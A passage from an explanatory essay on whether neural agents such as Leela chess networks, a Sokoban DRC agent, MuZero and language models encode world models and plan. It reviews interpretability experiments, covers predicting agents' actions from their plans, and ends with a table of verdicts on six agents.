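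Jenner and colleagues used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. Each has a single best line, in which the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The researchers altered each position slightly so that the best move changed, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original.

In layer 10, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55. One component of layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that connection, one of about 1.5 million, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

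A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in a network with random weights. These results are good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. A table of cached values would have no such intermediate step. But planning also involves comparing courses of action, and Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play at a time.

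In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the chess network Leela compares alternative lines of play, using 609 puzzles where it was almost evenly split between two first moves. Disrupting Leela's information about the third move of one line often made it favour the first move of the other, as expected if it compared both lines. Cruz also found weak evidence that the network contains information about the seventh move.

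Some of the evidence fits planning less well. Disrupting the square of the opponent's reply had little direct effect when that square differed from those of the player's own moves, although a planner needs to take the reply into account. Cruz's probes suggest that the network does encode the reply. The mechanisms also varied with the pattern of squares and with whether checkmate was near. Cruz accepts that the results can't show whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

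The network may find the right move by look-ahead and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would choose if the later layers did nothing. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer's move was right but the final output was wrong. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead, but the late layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice.

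When Sandmann and colleagues edited the network's activations to reduce this preference for safety, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. The search that produces the training targets would have given the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the targets did not cause these errors. The network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the position after its chosen move in 97% of cases, so a program that compared just those two positions would nearly always have chosen correctly.

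Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a starker failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, the network assigned a lower probability to a move that gives immediate checkmate (28.8%) than to another move (35.8%). Any program that tried every legal move would find the mate. Lin and colleagues traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defence, and found that it processes its candidate moves along largely parallel pathways.

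The chess networks therefore seem to combine absorbed search with some look-ahead of their own. They look ahead at future moves in difficult positions, but they check candidate moves less systematically than a search program does. Editing how a network encodes a knight's moves would better test whether it uses a model of the rules. If it plans with that encoding, its choices should change to fit the altered rule.

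### Predicting what an agent will do

The distinction matters in practice to anyone who has to supervise an agent, because a plan may reveal what the agent is about to do. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this in Sokoban with four agents:

- MuZero, which plans explicitly;
- Thinker, which also plans explicitly but learns for itself how to consult its model;
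- a DRC agent, the recurrent kind that stores routes in its activations, which they class as planning implicitly;
- IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that they class as non-planning.

A separate network had to predict an agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted only if all five were right. For MuZero, accuracy rose from 40% to 87% when the predictor also received the path that MuZero's search visited most. Thinker's plans were similarly helpful. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved accuracy only moderately.

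The DRC result doesn't show that the agent has no plan. Bush and colleagues tried to decode the action that their DRC agent would take a given number of steps ahead, and did only slightly better than a baseline. The agent stores its routes square by square, and you can't tell from a set of routes which one it will follow first. The moderate gain for IMPALA also calls for caution, since activations can improve predictions merely by encoding the current board in a more convenient form.

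Chung and colleagues also predicted the actions of DRC and IMPALA by running copies of them inside a separately trained model of the game. With an accurate model, these predictions were even better than those made by reading the explicit planners' plans. When the researchers made the models less accurate, predictions from the copies generally lost more accuracy than predictions from plans. Readable plans are therefore most useful when nobody can build a good simulator.

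A second task was to predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five steps. The activations of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because the colour has no effect on reward. The explicit planners' plans did help, but Chung and colleagues had trained all the world models to reproduce the whole board. The original MuZero wasn't trained this way, so its plans might be less informative about such events.

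### Language models

Language models complicate the question because they have usually learned a great deal before any reward training begins. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. Developers then often train it further with policy-gradient reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more probable. For an answer y to a prompt x, a simple version changes the weights θ in proportion to

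(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward and b is a baseline, such as the average reward of several answers. If one of four answers earns 1 and the others earn 0, the baseline is 0.25. The update pushes towards the successful answer with a weight of 0.75 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.25.

No term in this expression measures the accuracy of predictions about the environment, so this stage is model-free. But representing how events tend to lead to one another helps a network predict the text of a story, a laboratory report or a chess commentary. Finding a world model in the finished system therefore doesn't show that reward training alone produced it. To test that, researchers would need to apply the same probes and edits to the network before and after that stage.

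Reward training may still change what a network learned in pretraining. *ParaScopes* (2025) cites an earlier finding that training on human preferences changes how language models represent future text. Reward training could also lead a network to start using a world model it had already encoded, by rewarding answers that depend on that information.

Most evidence of internal planning comes from short pieces of text. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing "rabbit" changed the line it wrote.

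*What's the plan?* (2026) calls a language model's planning implicit when it takes place in the activations and explicit when the model writes it out. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that how far ahead models plan depends on the task, and that they keep information about correct continuations they do not use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes detecting information with a probe from finding where in the network changing that information alters the output. This is the same difference as between a world model that is encoded and one that is used.

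A planned rhyme shows that the network prepares its future output, as the Sokoban agent does with its routes. It is much weaker evidence of a world model, because the "environment" of a poem is trivial, with each chosen word simply added to the text. The evidence would be stronger if a network predicted how a program or a person would respond to each of several actions and used those predictions to choose one.

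Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning counts as decision-time planning if it compares possible actions by their predicted consequences and the answer depends on that comparison. Researchers can test for this dependence by changing one predicted consequence in the text and letting the model continue. If the model gives the same answer whatever the text predicts, the answer did not depend on the comparison.

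Absorbed search is a rival explanation for reasoning models too. Sandmann and colleagues point out that a reasoning model in effect searches among possible chains of thought, and that reinforcement learning on checkable answers trains the network to reproduce the successful ones. A model might then produce a familiar solution and its reasoning without comparing alternatives again. They leave open whether late layers also override correct solutions in mathematical reasoning, as late layers do in Leela.

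### Verdicts on six agents

The following verdicts apply the four claims to the main examples.

| Agent | Recoverable model | Encoded model | Used model | Plans when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learner, one reward | Sometimes | Doubtful | No | No |
| Successor learner | Yes | Long-run visits | Long-run visits | No |
| Many-goal Q-learner | Yes, with enough goals | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
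| Sokoban agent (DRC) | Not shown | In part | In part | Probably, in a limited way |
| MuZero with search | Doubtful | In part | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero with search switched off | Doubtful | In part | Not its dynamics function | Not shown |

An analyst can recover the transitions from a tabular Q-learner's table in favourable cases, such as the six-state example, but not in general. Even in those cases, a decoder has to find each successor by comparing entries across the table, whereas the agent only reads the Q-values for its current state.

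A successor learner stores and uses M, its predicted long-run visits to each state, rather than the transitions that inverting M would recover. It evaluates predicted consequences when it multiplies M by the current rewards. But it considers only where its old policy leads and forms no new course of action, so it does not plan.

P-learning can recover the transitions from a many-goal Q-learner, but this doesn't show that the agent stores or uses them. If the Q-values are in a table, the agent neither uses a model nor plans. A network might use a model or plan while computing its Q-values, but the extraction experiments did not examine its internal computations.

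The recovery theorems don't cover the Sokoban agent, but the edits to its activations are evidence that it has a partial model of pushes and obstacles. The agent chooses among candidate routes before it moves, though apparently not by comparing the rewards they would bring. This is why the last verdict is that it "probably" plans, in a "limited" way.

**MuZero with search.** Value equivalence generally doesn't let us recover the true transition probabilities from the network, but the network does encode which rewards follow familiar sequences of actions. We can fill in the last two columns by reading the program's code.

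**MuZero with search switched off** has the same weights, so the first two verdicts stay the same. But the agent now takes its move from the policy output for the current hidden state and never runs the dynamics function, so deleting that function wouldn't change any moves. The remaining network might still look ahead internally, as Leela's does. Nobody could tell from its score, because MuZero played nearly as well without search in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tasks.
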